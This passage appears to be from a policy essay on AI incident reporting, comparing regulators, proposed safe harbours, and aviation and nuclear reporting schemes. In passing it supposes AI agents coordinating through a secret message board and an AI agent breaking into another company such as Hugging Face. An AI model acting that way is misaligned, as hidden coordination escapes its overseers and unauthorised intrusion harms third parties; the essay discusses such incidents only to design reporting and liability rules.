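Current AI rules mostly don't separate receiving reports from enforcing the law. The EU's AI Office and New York's DIGIT each do both. In California, the emergency agency receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law, but the agency may pass reports to "appropriate" state agencies. NIST is the closest equivalent to NASA, since it has no power to punish developers.

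LawAI suggests a mild version for the EU. The AI Office would consider developers to be acting in good faith if they report all their incidents, and would concentrate on monitoring them instead of imposing sanctions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from liability. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

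Aviation's approach to incident reporting may not transfer well to AI. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands by deleting a name, but the EU's safety code was drafted with the expectation that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. If a report described 1,200 agents using a secret message board, anyone in the industry could guess which company it came from. A detailed report could also reveal to rival companies what an unreleased model can do.

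A safe harbour would also serve a different purpose for AI developers than for pilots. Pilots who report mistakes do so to protect their licences, and they already have a strong reason to fly safely because they could die in a crash. When an AI agent breaks into another company, the victim suffers much of the harm. If a safe harbour also spared the developer from paying for the damage, the developer would have less reason to prevent the next break-in.

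The limits on the American aviation waiver are a useful guide for AI. The waiver excludes accidents and crimes, and pilots can't use it if they were found in violation during the previous five years. A developer running millions of agents would soon fail a condition like that last one. A sensible safe harbour for AI would protect reports of near misses and of failures that nobody else had noticed, but it would not cancel the developer's liability to a victim such as Hugging Face.

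Nuclear power is probably a better model for the companies themselves. It also has few operators, and they must report listed events under their own names to a regulator that keeps inspectors at every plant. Aviation is a better model for the people who work at AI companies. An engineer who saw a warning in May could report it in confidence to an agency with no power to punish anyone, even if the company preferred to wait. The agency would have to be careful with the details, because so few people may know about an incident that their managers could easily guess who reported it.
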